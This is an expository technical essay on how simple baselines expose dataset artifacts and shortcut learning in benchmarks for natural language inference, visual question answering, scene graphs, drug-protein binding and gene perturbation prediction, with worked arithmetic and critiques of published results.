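Risse and colleagues concede that they did not prove that the published systems rely on spurious features, but they later call spurious correlations "the only plausible explanation" for the high scores. The label errors in BigVul make a narrower version of that claim convincing for that dataset, namely that the best system has learned to predict which functions are labelled vulnerable, whether or not they contain a flaw. It could be doing so from word counts, the arrangement of the code or both.

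## When the claim is about combining inputs: sentence pairs and questions about images

Some tasks give a model two inputs, such as a pair of sentences or a question and a photograph, and ask how they relate. The usual check is a partial-input baseline, which is a model that sees only one of the inputs. If it scores well, a model can solve part of the benchmark without relating the two inputs.

### Guessing a relation from one sentence

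In natural language inference, a model classifies whether a hypothesis must be true given a premise (entailment), can't be true (contradiction) or might be true (neutral). If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" follows from it and "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts it. The labels would swap if the premise were about two cats on a sofa.

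A model that receives only the hypothesis should therefore do no better than guessing the most common label, unless hypotheses with different labels also differ in style or content. They do differ in SNLI, where paid online workers read photo captions and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. Each caption serves as a premise for all three labels, so the premise alone is almost useless for predicting the label, but the hypotheses aren't balanced in this way.

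Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier on counts of words and adjacent word pairs in the hypothesis. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied sources, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, where the same baseline scores about 35%.

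The classifier could score 67% even if only half of the hypotheses gave away their labels, because guessing at random among the three labels on the rest would bring it to 50% + 50%/3, or about 67%. Even so, the best inference model that Gururangan and colleagues retested scored 86.5%, so the classifier achieved 63% of that model's improvement over always choosing the most common label, without using the premise.

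To find the telltale words, they ranked words by pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label)) ]

This measure is high when a word and a label appear together more often than they would by chance. Entailed hypotheses tend to use general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", while neutral ones add details such as "tall" or "sad". Contradictions often contain "nobody" or "sleeping", since a worker can contradict almost any caption about an activity by writing that the person is asleep. Length is also a clue, because half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral. Some of these habits may come from the instructions, whose worked example was the one about the dogs.

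Each of these words is fairly rare, so the classifier has to combine many weak clues. It cannot detect another clue: 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of check on ten datasets, using a neural network that reads only the hypothesis, with its words in order. The network did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the datasets.

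| Dataset | Labeled pairs | Hypothesis only | Most common label | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 550,000 | 69.0% | 34.3% | +34.7 |
| MultiNLI (development set) | 425,000 | 55.5% | 35.5% | +20.1 |
| SPR | 150,000 | 86.6% | 65.4% | +21.1 |
| FN+ | 150,000 | 61.1% | 57.5% | +3.6 |
| JOCI | 30,000 | 62.6% | 57.3% | +5.4 |
| SciTail | 25,000 | 66.6% | 60.0% | +6.5 |
| SICK | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% | 0 |
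| MPE | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% | 0 |
| ADD-1 | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% | 0 |
| DPR | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |

On the last four datasets, the network always predicted the most common label. These are also the four smallest datasets, so it may have had too little data to learn any cues. The results are therefore weak evidence that these datasets are free of artifacts.

On SPR, the network beat the best published system, which used both sentences and scored 80.6%. SPR's hypotheses, such as "The judge was aware of the dismissing", come from templates. Judges are usually aware of what they dismiss, so part of the score may reflect ordinary world knowledge. Poliak and colleagues accept that using such knowledge may be a justifiable part of understanding language, though it isn't what the task was meant to test.

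### Hypotheses written by language models

Language models are now a cheap substitute for paid workers, but they leave stronger artifacts in the data. For *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave three language models essentially the same instructions as the SNLI workers and a third of the SNLI training captions. They trained hypothesis-only classifiers on each set of hypotheses and on a matching part of SNLI, and checked 300 labels from each set by hand.

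| Writer of the hypotheses | Labels judged correct | Naive Bayes on word counts | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI workers | 92.7% | 64% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.7% | 80% | 86% |
| Llama 2 70B | 89.7% | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 92% | 96% |

GPT-4's hypotheses have the most accurate labels and are also the easiest to classify without the premise, so checking labels by hand does not protect against artifacts. The hypotheses are easy to classify because GPT-4 repeats phrases. For example, "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of its roughly 44,500 contradictions, because hardly anyone in the captions is swimming.

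A BERT classifier trained on the workers' hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on the workers' own. GPT-4's hypotheses seem to contain many of the same giveaways as people's, but more consistently. In a longer version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), naive Bayes with ten words as features scored above 60% on all three machine-written sets, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label. These results are for unfiltered output from models that are now old, so a newer model or a more careful prompt might produce fewer giveaways.

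The check is much weaker when the baseline isn't trained. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which presents an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports a hypothesis-only test done by prompting two versions of Google's Gemma model. Their F1 was 77% to 88% with both sentences and 21% to 29% without the premise. Since the scores without the premise are below the random baseline of 33.3%, the paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts.

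But a prompted model does not learn which words go with which labels in this dataset. Without a premise, the sensible answer is "neutral", and always giving it would produce a macro F1 of only about 17% on balanced data. We would expect scores this low from a model that defaults to "neutral", whether or not the hypotheses contain artifacts. A classifier trained on the hypotheses alone would be a better test.

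### Questions about images, without the images

Benchmarks for models that take images as well as text have the same weakness. A "blind" test asks the questions without the images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports blind tests of four leading models on six image and video benchmarks, where the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The models often described images that didn't exist and reasoned from those descriptions, so plausible reasoning about an image is poor evidence that a model used one.

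The 70% to 80% figure is a ratio of two accuracies, and it overstates the problem because it counts lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about medical scans. A model that is right 80% of the time with the scans and guesses at random without them would still keep 50/80, or 63%, of its accuracy.

Asadi and colleagues' later counts don't fit their further claim that the text alone contributed more than the images in every case. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 335 of 1,042 questions about microscope images (32%) without the images and 68.8% with them, so the images added about 37 points.

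The wording of a blind test affects the result. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks tested when it was told the image was missing and asked to guess than when it was asked the question without any mention of the missing image. Blind tests commonly ask for a guess, so they may miss some of what a model can do without images.

Blind tests also need repeating. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of 522 visual reasoning tasks, gave a model three blind attempts at each task. It passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 on all three attempts. Many of the questions, such as whether a rowing boat passed in front of another boat or behind it, have two possible answers. On average, a model that guesses at random will get seven eighths of such questions right at least once in three attempts, but only one eighth right all three times.

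Like the SEA-NLI check, these blind tests use models that weren't trained on the benchmark. Asadi and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it outscored every leading multimodal model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Unlike the radiologists, it had trained on about 573,000 questions in the style of the test. The result is strong evidence that a model can do very well on ReXVQA without X-rays, but no evidence that the other models ignored them.

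### Training on the test set

Most benchmarks for multimodal models have no training set, so there is nothing obvious to train a blind baseline on. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose using the test set itself. Their Test-set Stress-Test works as follows:

1. Divide the test questions at random into five folds.
2. Fine-tune a text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, answer options and correct answers in four of the folds.
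3. Score it on the fifth fold. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. For a numerical question, it is partial credit for how close the answer is.
4. Repeat until each fold has been the fifth one. Every question x then has a score s(x) from a model that never trained on it.
5. Average the scores, and subtract the average that the same model gets before any fine-tuning.

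The whole procedure takes about 36 minutes on one GPU for VSI-Bench, which has 5,130 questions about videos of rooms. The other benchmarks in the table cover spatial questions about images (CV-Bench), general video (VideoMME), questions selected to require vision (MMStar) and university-level subjects (MMMU). The last column shows ordinary accuracy, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

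| Benchmark | Qwen before training | Qwen after training | Gain (points) | GPT-4o without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0% (multiple choice only) |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8% |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6% |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | not tested |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3% |

(Brown and colleagues calculated the gains before rounding.)

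The gain measures statistical cues that a model can learn from other questions in the same benchmark. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". In CV-Bench, 64 questions ask whether a set of books or another object is closer, and the answer is the books in 60 of them. Software generated most of these questions from templates, which probably helps explain the regular patterns.

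On MMMU, by contrast, training on the questions gained almost nothing, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. It must be using something it learned in pretraining, such as the medicine or economics the questions cover, or possibly the questions themselves if they leaked into its training data. Brown and colleagues also found that blind scores rise with the size of the language model on MMMU but stay flat on VSI-Bench.

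Running only one of the two tests can therefore be misleading. In a blind test, an untrained Qwen scores nearly the same on MMStar (24.2) as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5), but training adds 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench. The two tests still don't perfectly separate knowledge from statistics, because training might also remind a model of something it already knew or teach it how to format its answers. Before training, many of Qwen's answers on CV-Bench began with a word instead of an option letter, and the researchers gave those answers the score expected from a random guess. Counting them as wrong would have raised the gain from 13.1 to 18.4 points.

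Brown and colleagues also trained a random forest on hand-made features of each question, such as the objects it mentions and how often each option is correct in the other folds. The forest runs in seconds and shows which cues matter. For questions about an object's size, nearly all of its predictive power came from the average size of that kind of object in the training folds. Dishwashers, for example, average 90 centimeters with a standard deviation of 3, so a model can estimate a dishwasher's size without the video.

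Features like these can easily leak the answer. The average size of dishwashers in the other four folds is a legitimate feature, but one that the code looks up using the held-out question's own answer is not. To test for leaks, Brown and colleagues suggest shuffling the answers in the held-out fold and recomputing its features. If any feature changes, there is a leak.

The forest scored 43.0% on VSI-Bench. The per-task frequency baseline, which gives the most common answer to each type of question, scored 34.0%. This is a frequency table with the question type as its only category, so the other 9 points must come from finer cues such as which object the question is about. It also puts Qwen's 17.9-point gain in perspective. Qwen started about 9 points below the frequency baseline, so learning the most common answer to each type of question could account for roughly half of its gain. (The scoring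 rules differ a little, so this is only approximate.)

Several questions can be about the same room, and random folds can split them between training and test data, which helps the forest. When Brown and colleagues kept all the questions about a room in one fold, the forest's score fell from 43.0% to 38.8%, halving its lead over the frequency baseline. Qwen's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

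A model that never trains on the test answers can still learn the same cues from other questions made with the same templates. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model, on 10,000 such questions about different rooms. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video, from 36.7 to 57.1, and by 18.8 points without video, from 25.9 to 44.7. Someone who knew only the gain with video would probably have concluded that the model had become much better at spatial reasoning.

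### Removing the easy questions

Repairing a dataset by deleting the items that the baseline gets right can create new artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of "no", which usually marks a contradiction in SNLI. If every contradiction containing "no" is deleted, the word becomes a reliable sign that the label is something else. Deletion also removes legitimate examples, such as those that teach a model that a dog is an animal, which it ought to learn.

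AFLite, an algorithm that first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), tries to avoid new artifacts by filtering in small steps and checking again after each one. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI:

1. Train RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on a tenth of the data, then use it to turn each remaining item into a fixed list of numbers.
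2. Split the items at random many times. Each time, train a linear classifier on one part and predict the labels of the other.
3. Give each item a predictability score, the share of its predictions that were correct.
4. Delete the items with the highest scores, up to a set number, but keep any that score below a threshold.
5. Repeat until the dataset reaches its target size or too few items pass the threshold.

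This cut SNLI from 550,000 pairs to 182,000, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92% to 62%. That drop is weaker evidence of shortcut learning than it looks, because the filter used RoBERTa's own representations of both sentences to choose which pairs to delete. It removed pairs that were easy for RoBERTa, whether the model could solve them with a shortcut or by correctly combining the two sentences.

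Tests on other data are more useful. Le Bras and colleagues compared models trained on the full data, the filtered data and a random subset the same size as the filtered data. The random subset was needed to separate the effect of filtering from that of having less data. HANS is a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that answer "entailment" whenever two sentences share their words. On its three categories, models trained on the filtered data scored 94%, 46% and 39%, compared with 88%, 28% and 22% for the full data and 57%, 20% and 14% for the random subset.

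The HANS scores cover only pairs where the right answer is not "entailment", so a model that simply answered "entailment" less often would also improve. Results on other tests were mixed, and the random subset was the best of the three on questions that require world knowledge.

Brown and colleagues pruned VSI-Bench with Iterative Bias Pruning, a method adapted from AFLite's loop. It deletes the questions with the highest s(x) in batches and recomputes the scores after each batch. Since s(x) comes from a model without images, the method targets questions that are easy to answer blind, without removing those that are easy only with the images.

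They also released VSI-Bench-Debiased, which they pruned with hand-written filters for each type of question instead of that algorithm. The filters use statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for its kind. The table gives the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B's scores before and after pruning. The last column is its score with video minus its blind score.

| Version of VSI-Bench | Questions removed | Blind | With video | Difference |
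|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 44.7 | 57.1 | 12.4 |
| Hand-written filters | 54% | 32.0 | 48.7 | 16.7 |
| Iterative Bias Pruning, by question type | 54% | not reported | not reported | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| Random removal | 54% | not reported | not reported | 12.2 to 12.4 |

Removing questions at random barely changed the difference, so the increase depends on which questions are removed. The automatic method produced about half the increase that the hand-written filters did. A milder version, which removed 19.5% of the questions, did no better than removing the same share at random.

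Pruning has considerable drawbacks. It removed more than half of the benchmark and changed the mix of questions, because the filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and 2% of the easy ones. Without video, a model can still get about two thirds of the score it gets with video. Brown and colleagues warn that pruning can create new answer patterns. For example, if the filters removed most of the questions with the answer "2", a model could learn to avoid that answer. They didn't rerun the stress test on the pruned version.

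The choice of diagnostic also matters a lot. In one comparison, the language model and the random forest together selected 1,132 questions for removal, but only 68 were selected by both, partly because the two methods used different budgets and ranking rules.

Asadi and colleagues take a simpler approach and delete every question that any of the models under comparison answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed 74% to 77% of the questions in each of three benchmarks. Much of that could be luck, since if three models guessed independently on a question with five options, at least one would be right 49% of the time.

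Their method also skews the scores, because it keeps only questions that every model answered wrong without the image. A model that relies on the text will now tend to do worse than chance. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the microscopy questions fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The researchers rightly say that the new scores are only useful for comparing the same models with one another. Even those comparisons are noisy, since the rankings that changed involve models one or two points apart on about 500 questions.

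Balancing a benchmark avoids some of these problems. Gururangan and colleagues note that artifacts don't make any single example wrong, and they suggest spreading the telltale words evenly across the labels instead of deleting items. Brown and colleagues mention VQA v2 as an early case. This benchmark of questions about photographs pairs a question with two similar images that have different answers. If every question had such a pair, a model that received only the question could get at most half of the answers right. Collecting the second image takes extra work, and the pairing doesn't remove shortcuts in the images themselves.

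### Training a model to ignore the shortcut

Another kind of repair keeps all the data and changes how the model learns from it. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a bias-only model, such as one that receives only the hypothesis. They then train the main model as part of a "product of experts", which multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label:

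p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

Here p is the main model's list of probabilities, b is the bias-only model's, and the softmax rescales the products so that they add up to 1. Training adjusts only the main model, to make p̂ accurate. At test time, the main model runs alone.

Suppose the hypothesis contains "nobody" and the bias-only model gives 90% to contradiction and 5% to each of the other labels. If the main model gives each label a third, the product is also 90% contradiction. When that is the correct label, the error is already small, so training teaches the main model little about "nobody". When the correct label is entailment, the main model has to give entailment about 90% to bring the product up to 50%. It therefore learns mostly from the examples that the shortcut gets wrong.

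The formula assumes that, once the label is known, the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent. Clark and colleagues tested what happens when they aren't. They added two tokens to each training hypothesis. The first usually matched the label, and the second showed whether the first was reliable. When the second token marked the first as unreliable, the main model learned to cancel out the bias-only model. In testing, it was biased against the label suggested by the first token, giving it a probability of only 22.5%, when an unbiased model would give it 33%.

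To fix this, they multiply log b by a factor that the main model learns for each input, so it can switch off the bias-only model. This brought the figure to 34.5%. But the main model can also set the factor to zero for every input and go back to using the shortcut, so they add a penalty to discourage this.

Some gains were large, including 12 points on a version of VQA whose common answers differ between training and testing. For example, the usual answer to "What sport" questions might be "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. A model that overcorrects by avoiding the common training answers can also score well on such a test. The researchers had no separate validation data with this kind of shift, so they used the test set to choose the strength of the penalty, which they acknowledge is an important caveat.

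A newer result on SNLI is less convincing. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, reports that accuracy barely changed, from 89.30% to 89.10%, while agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. Despite the title, the method isn't a product of experts. It gives each training example a weight of

w = 1 / (cᵏ + ε)

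where c is the hypothesis-only model's confidence in its favorite label, k is 1.5 and ε is a tiny constant. Clark and colleagues tested a similar reweighting as a baseline, and found that it does poorly when the shortcut affects nearly every example to the same degree.

The paper gives two accuracies for the hypothesis-only model, 57.7% and 45.8%. The 57.7% figure can't be right for this experiment. The main model is wrong on only 10.9% of the items, so both models would be right on at least 46.8%, but they agree on only 45.00%. The 45.8% figure is possible, but it is far below the 67% to 72% that other hypothesis-only models get on SNLI. A model that weak misses most of the artifacts, and reweighting can only reduce the main model's reliance on artifacts the hypothesis-only model has learned.

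Lower agreement isn't always better, either. A perfect classifier would agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever that model was right, which is 45.8% of the time. Agreement of 45.00% is slightly below that, and a classifier with much lower agreement would have to get more answers wrong.

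## When the claim is about new combinations: scene relations, binding and gene perturbation

Some models predict how two things interact, such as a man and a horse in a photograph, a drug and a protein, or a switched-off gene and the other genes in a cell. Developers often claim that these models can handle combinations absent from the training data. A good baseline for testing this claim uses only averages from the training data, such as how often each part interacts with anything or which relation is most common for that kind of pair.

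### Scene relations

A scene graph describes a photograph as labeled boxes around objects and the relations between them, such as "woman riding motorcycle". In *Neural Motifs*, Zellers, Yatskar and colleagues (2017) studied Visual Genome, a collection of about 100,000 images that people annotated this way. For two objects known to be related, guessing the most common relation for their labels, without using the image, was right 70% of the time. The right relation was among the five most common for that pair of labels 97% of the time.

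The FREQ baseline runs an object detector on the image, then looks up the two objects' labels in a frequency table like the one described earlier, but without smoothing. It therefore gives the same answer for a man riding a horse as for a man leading one. A stronger version, FREQ-OVERLAP, allows a relation only if the two objects' boxes intersect, so it uses some information about their arrangement.

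The metric is recall at K, the share of annotated relations that appear among a model's K highest-ranked guesses. Annotators left out many true relations, so precision could count correct guesses as wrong. The table gives recall at 50 for three versions of the task. The last column averages recall at 50 and at 100 over all three.

| Model | Only the image given | Boxes given | Boxes and labels given | Average |
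|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous best, rerun | 20.7 | 34.6 | 59.3 | 39.3 |
| FREQ | 23.5 | 32.4 | 59.9 | 40.2 |
| FREQ-OVERLAP | 26.2 | 32.3 | 60.6 | 40.7 |
| MotifNet without context | 26.2 | 34.8 | 63.7 | 42.4 |
| MotifNet | 27.2 | 35.8 | 65.2 | 43.6 |

The previous best was a network that passes messages between objects and relations. Its published average was 25.3, but it reached 39.3 after Zellers and colleagues rebuilt the network with their own detector and settings. If they had used the published figure, FREQ-OVERLAP would have appeared to lead by 15.4 points instead of 1.4.

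Even the 1.4 points come mostly from one version of the task. FREQ-OVERLAP gains 5.5 points when it receives only the image, loses 2.4 when it receives the boxes, and gains 1.1 when it receives boxes and labels. (The paper's text puts the last gain at 6.5 points, which doesn't match its table.) The version with boxes and labels is the cleanest test of recognizing relations, since every model starts from the same correct labels. On that version the network did no better than a lookup table, even if the smaller figure is the right one.

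MotifNet, Zellers and colleagues' network, beats FREQ-OVERLAP by 2.9 points on average. A version that uses the visual features of each pair, but no context from the rest of the image, gains 1.7 of those points. The image therefore helps with relations, though not by much on this metric. MotifNet also learns a separate score for every relation given the two labels, so it has something like a frequency table built in.

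The researchers also replaced the relation predictions in another published network, MSDN, with the table's training frequencies. With boxes and labels given, recall at 50 was 56.0, compared with 42.3 for the best results MSDN's developers could reproduce. The original MSDN paper had reported 67.0.

Averaging recall over relation types gives rare types as much weight as common ones. Half of the annotated relations are geometric, such as "above", and another 41% are possessive, such as "has". Activities like "carrying" and "eating" make up only 9% of the relations but account for 24 of the 50 types. Suppose one model finds only the geometric and possessive relations, but finds all of them, while another finds 75% of the relations of every type. The first has higher overall recall, at 91% versus 75%. If we calculate recall for each type and then average, the first model drops to 46% (23 of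 50 types), while the second stays at 75%.

Later work on scene graphs often reports this average over types as "mean recall". Zellers and colleagues use the same phrase for their average over tasks and values of K, so the two figures aren't comparable.

A frequency table does badly on the average over types because it rarely predicts uncommon relations, but it is easy to adapt. With one guess per pair, the table maximizes this average by predicting the relation y with the highest P(y | a, b)/P(y), where a and b are the object labels. Suppose the relation between a man and a horse is "on" in 60% of cases and "riding" in 40%, while "on" makes up 30% of all relations and "riding" 2%. The ratios are 2 and 20, so the adapted table predicts "riding". A network that does well on rare relations should have to beat this adapted table before anyone credits its performance to its use of the image.

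### Binding between molecules and proteins

Many drugs work by binding to a protein. A binding model takes descriptions of a molecule and a protein and predicts whether the two will bind. If we treat known bindings as the edges of a graph, the degree of a molecule is its number of known partners. Some molecules have a high degree because they bind to many proteins, and others because chemists have studied them more.

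A degree-based baseline ignores the chemistry and uses only each part's record in the training data. Let r_m be the share of the molecule's training pairs that bind, r_p the same share for the protein, and r the share for all pairs. If the two records are independent once the label is known, then

odds of binding = odds(r_m) × odds(r_p) / odds(r)

where odds(r) is r/(1 − r). Suppose half of all pairs bind, the molecule binds in 18 of its 20 training pairs and the protein in 12 of its 20. The odds are 9 × 1.5 / 1 = 13.5, so the baseline gives this pair a 93% chance of binding. It would give the same answer if someone replaced the molecule and the protein with arbitrary ID numbers.

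The way researchers choose negative examples can make this shortcut much stronger. If a database mostly records successful bindings, they may create negatives by pairing molecules and proteins at random. If each molecule gets 5 random negatives, one with 40 known partners has positive labels on 89% of its pairs, while one with a single known partner has them on 17%. The label therefore depends partly on how much researchers have studied the molecule. Giving every molecule and protein as many negatives as positives would remove this difference in positive rates.

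The baseline's performance also depends on the choice of test pairs. If both the molecule and the protein occur in other training pairs, the baseline can use both of their records. If only the molecule is new, it can use only the protein's record. If both are new, it has only the label prior, and its AUROC is 0.5. A binding model that scores well when both have been seen in training but close to chance when both are new has probably learned which molecules and proteins bind often.

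The baseline is also useless to a chemist who wants a drug for one particular protein. It ranks molecules by r_m alone, so the ranking is the same for every protein.

### Gene perturbation

Biologists can use CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to switch off a gene or change how active it is, then measure the expression (roughly, the activity) of thousands of genes in each cell. Testing every gene this way is expensive, and testing every pair is much more expensive, so researchers want models that predict the results of experiments nobody has run.

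The simplest version of the task is a yes/no question, such as whether perturbing gene A changes the expression of gene B. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen tested a majority vote that ignores A and predicts the most common answer for B in the training data. It was right 62% to 80% of the time on curated benchmarks but did far worse on the full, unfiltered data. Some genes respond to almost any perturbation, much as some molecules bind to almost any protein.

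*Plausibility Is Not Prediction* (2026) scores each responding gene separately and then averages the scores. For any one responding gene, the majority vote gives every perturbation the same answer, so it can't rank them and its AUROC is 0.5. The same approach would work for binding, with one score for each protein.

The harder version of the task is to predict the expression of every gene. The usual baselines are:

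- **No change.** Predict the expression of untreated control cells.
- **Training mean.** Predict the average expression over all the perturbations in the training set. This is the equivalent of the label prior.
- **Additive.** For a double perturbation of genes A and B, predict y_A + y_B − y_control, where y_A and y_B are the results of perturbing each gene alone. If a gene's expression is 5 in control cells, 7 after perturbing A and 6 after perturbing B, the prediction is 8.
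- **Linear.** Describe each responding gene and each perturbed gene with a short list of numbers, and fit a table of weights that connects the two lists.

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven deep learning models with these baselines. Five were foundation models, which are trained on data from very many cells before being adapted to a task. The best known of these is scGPT. One of the other two, GEARS, is a graph network that uses Gene Ontology, a database of gene functions.

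The test of double perturbations used an experiment that boosted 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single perturbations and half of the pairs, and were tested on the other 62 pairs, across five random splits. All the models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline, which never uses data from pairs. The result was the same with other metrics and selections of genes.

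The additive baseline assumes that the two perturbations don't interact, so the researchers also tested whether the models could find interactions. They defined an interaction as a result too far from the additive prediction to be noise. They counted a model as predicting an interaction for a gene when its prediction differed from the additive one by more than a threshold. No model found interactions better than the no-change baseline.

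A baseline that predicts no change can still find interactions. Suppose perturbing A or B alone raises a gene's expression by 2, so the additive prediction for perturbing both is an increase of 4. The no-change baseline predicts 0 and flags the gene because the two predictions are far apart. If the true increase is 2.5, the flag is correct. Interactions of this kind, where the combined effect is weaker than the sum, were the most common. The baseline in effect assumes that large effects won't add up fully, and the deep models did no better than this baseline.

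For single genes absent from the training data, no deep model consistently beat the training mean or the linear model. The researchers then gave the linear model the gene embeddings learned by scGPT and another foundation model. This version beat the training mean but didn't consistently beat the linear model that used only the training data. Only a linear model pretrained on a separate perturbation dataset consistently beat the other approaches. Pretraining on perturbation data was therefore more useful than pretraining on millions of ordinary cells.

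The comparison looks reasonably fair. The researchers mostly used each model's default settings and asked its developers to review the code. However, they acknowledge that they tested only four datasets, all from cancer cells.

Earlier papers had used weaker baselines. For single-gene perturbations, *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared GEARS with a no-change baseline, a method based on gene regulatory networks, and CPA, an older deep learning model that isn't designed for unseen perturbations. It didn't compare GEARS with the training mean. The linear model in scGPT's benchmark seems to have predicted no change for any unseen perturbation.

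### Raw expression and change

The choice of metric has a large effect here. Suppose a cell has five genes, with expression in arbitrary units:

| Gene | Control | After the perturbation | Training mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 14 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 11 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.97 because gene 1 is much more active than gene 5 under every perturbation. But the perturbation changed the genes by (+1, −1, 0, 0, 0), while the training mean predicts (+0.5, +0.5, 0, 0, −1), and the correlation between those changes is exactly 0.

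Gao (2026), in *The Delta Gap*, found the same pattern in real data on 509 unseen perturbations and 5,000 genes:

| Model | Correlation on raw expression | Correlation on change from control |
|---|---|---|
| Training mean | 0.986 | 0.267 |
| GEARS | 0.977 | 0.076 |

Raw scores are high partly because, as in the example, the differences between genes are much larger than the changes a perturbation causes. Gao attributes the high scores to the thousands of genes that don't respond, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the raw correlation is about 0.98 even among the tenth of genes that respond most.

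The correlation on change doesn't measure perturbation-specific prediction, although Gao also treats it as if it did. The training mean makes the same prediction for every perturbation, so its score of 0.267 must come from changes that many perturbations share. Suppose every perturbation in the example also causes the same stress response, (+1, +1, 0, 0, −2). The observed change becomes (+2, 0, 0, 0, −2), and the training mean predicts (+1.5, +1.5, 0, 0, −3). Their correlation rises from 0 to 0.87, although the training mean still contains nothing specific to this perturbation.

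The GEARS figure also needs some caution. Gao used only 30 cells per perturbation because of limited computer memory, which makes the data noisier. Gao also describes the cells in a second dataset as lung cancer cells, but Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues identify them as K562, a leukemia line. The paper is inconsistent about whether it calculates one correlation per perturbation or pools them. Adding the correlation on change to GEARS's training objective raised its score from 0.076 to 0.179, so part of the gap comes from what the model was trained to do. The retrained model still scored below the training mean, though it was better at predicting whether each gene's expression would rise or fall (68.0% to 56.7%).

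In *Systema*, Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the response different perturbations share. In one dataset, 46% of perturbed cells were in the first growth phase of the cell cycle, compared with 25% of control cells, probably because many different perturbations damage chromosomes and make cells stop dividing. GEARS scored higher on the correlation on change in datasets where the perturbations had more similar effects (a correlation of 0.95 across ten datasets). On the same metric, the training mean beat GEARS, scGPT and CPA on unseen single genes in all ten datasets.

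To fix this, they measure changes relative to the average perturbed cell instead of control cells. In the example, the observed change is then (+0.5, −1.5, 0, 0, +1) with or without the stress response, because the shared part cancels. All the models scored low on this metric, with scGPT slightly ahead.

With the new reference, the training mean predicts a change of about zero for every gene, which leaves nothing meaningful to correlate. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) note in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions* that it is unclear what a good baseline for this metric would be.

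### Do bad metrics hide real gains?

Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, argue that the deep models' poor results are due to the metrics. They tested 13 metrics on 14 datasets, checking whether each metric scored a prediction known to be good (the positive control) clearly better than an uninformative one (the negative control). Mean squared error and the correlation on change from control often failed this test, while rank-based metrics and metrics that give responsive genes more weight passed. On the metrics that passed, the deep models beat the training mean, no-change and linear baselines, and in some cases the additive baseline too.

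Simple arithmetic supports the complaint about squared error. Suppose a perturbation changes 20 of 5,000 genes by 1 unit each, and measurement noise adds 0.05 to the average squared error of every gene. Predicting no change gives a total squared error of 270, with 20 from the missed changes and 250 from noise. A perfect prediction still gives 250, only 7% less. On the 20 genes that respond, the total is 21 for predicting no change and 1 for a perfect prediction. *Needles in the Haystack* describes the same problem, in which an average prediction is right for most genes and wrong for the few that matter.

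In *PerturBench*, Wu, Nassar and colleagues (2024) used data from a real drug experiment to test how well models predict a drug's effect in a type of cell in which they had never seen that drug. One baseline received only the type of cell, not the drug. Its error was 0.023, the same as that of their version of SAMS-VAE, a published deep model. They also measured how often predictions for other drugs were at least as close to the observed result as the prediction for the right drug, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The baseline scored 0.50 and SAMS-VAE scored 0.17, so SAMS-VAE could tell the drugs apart even though its error was no lower.

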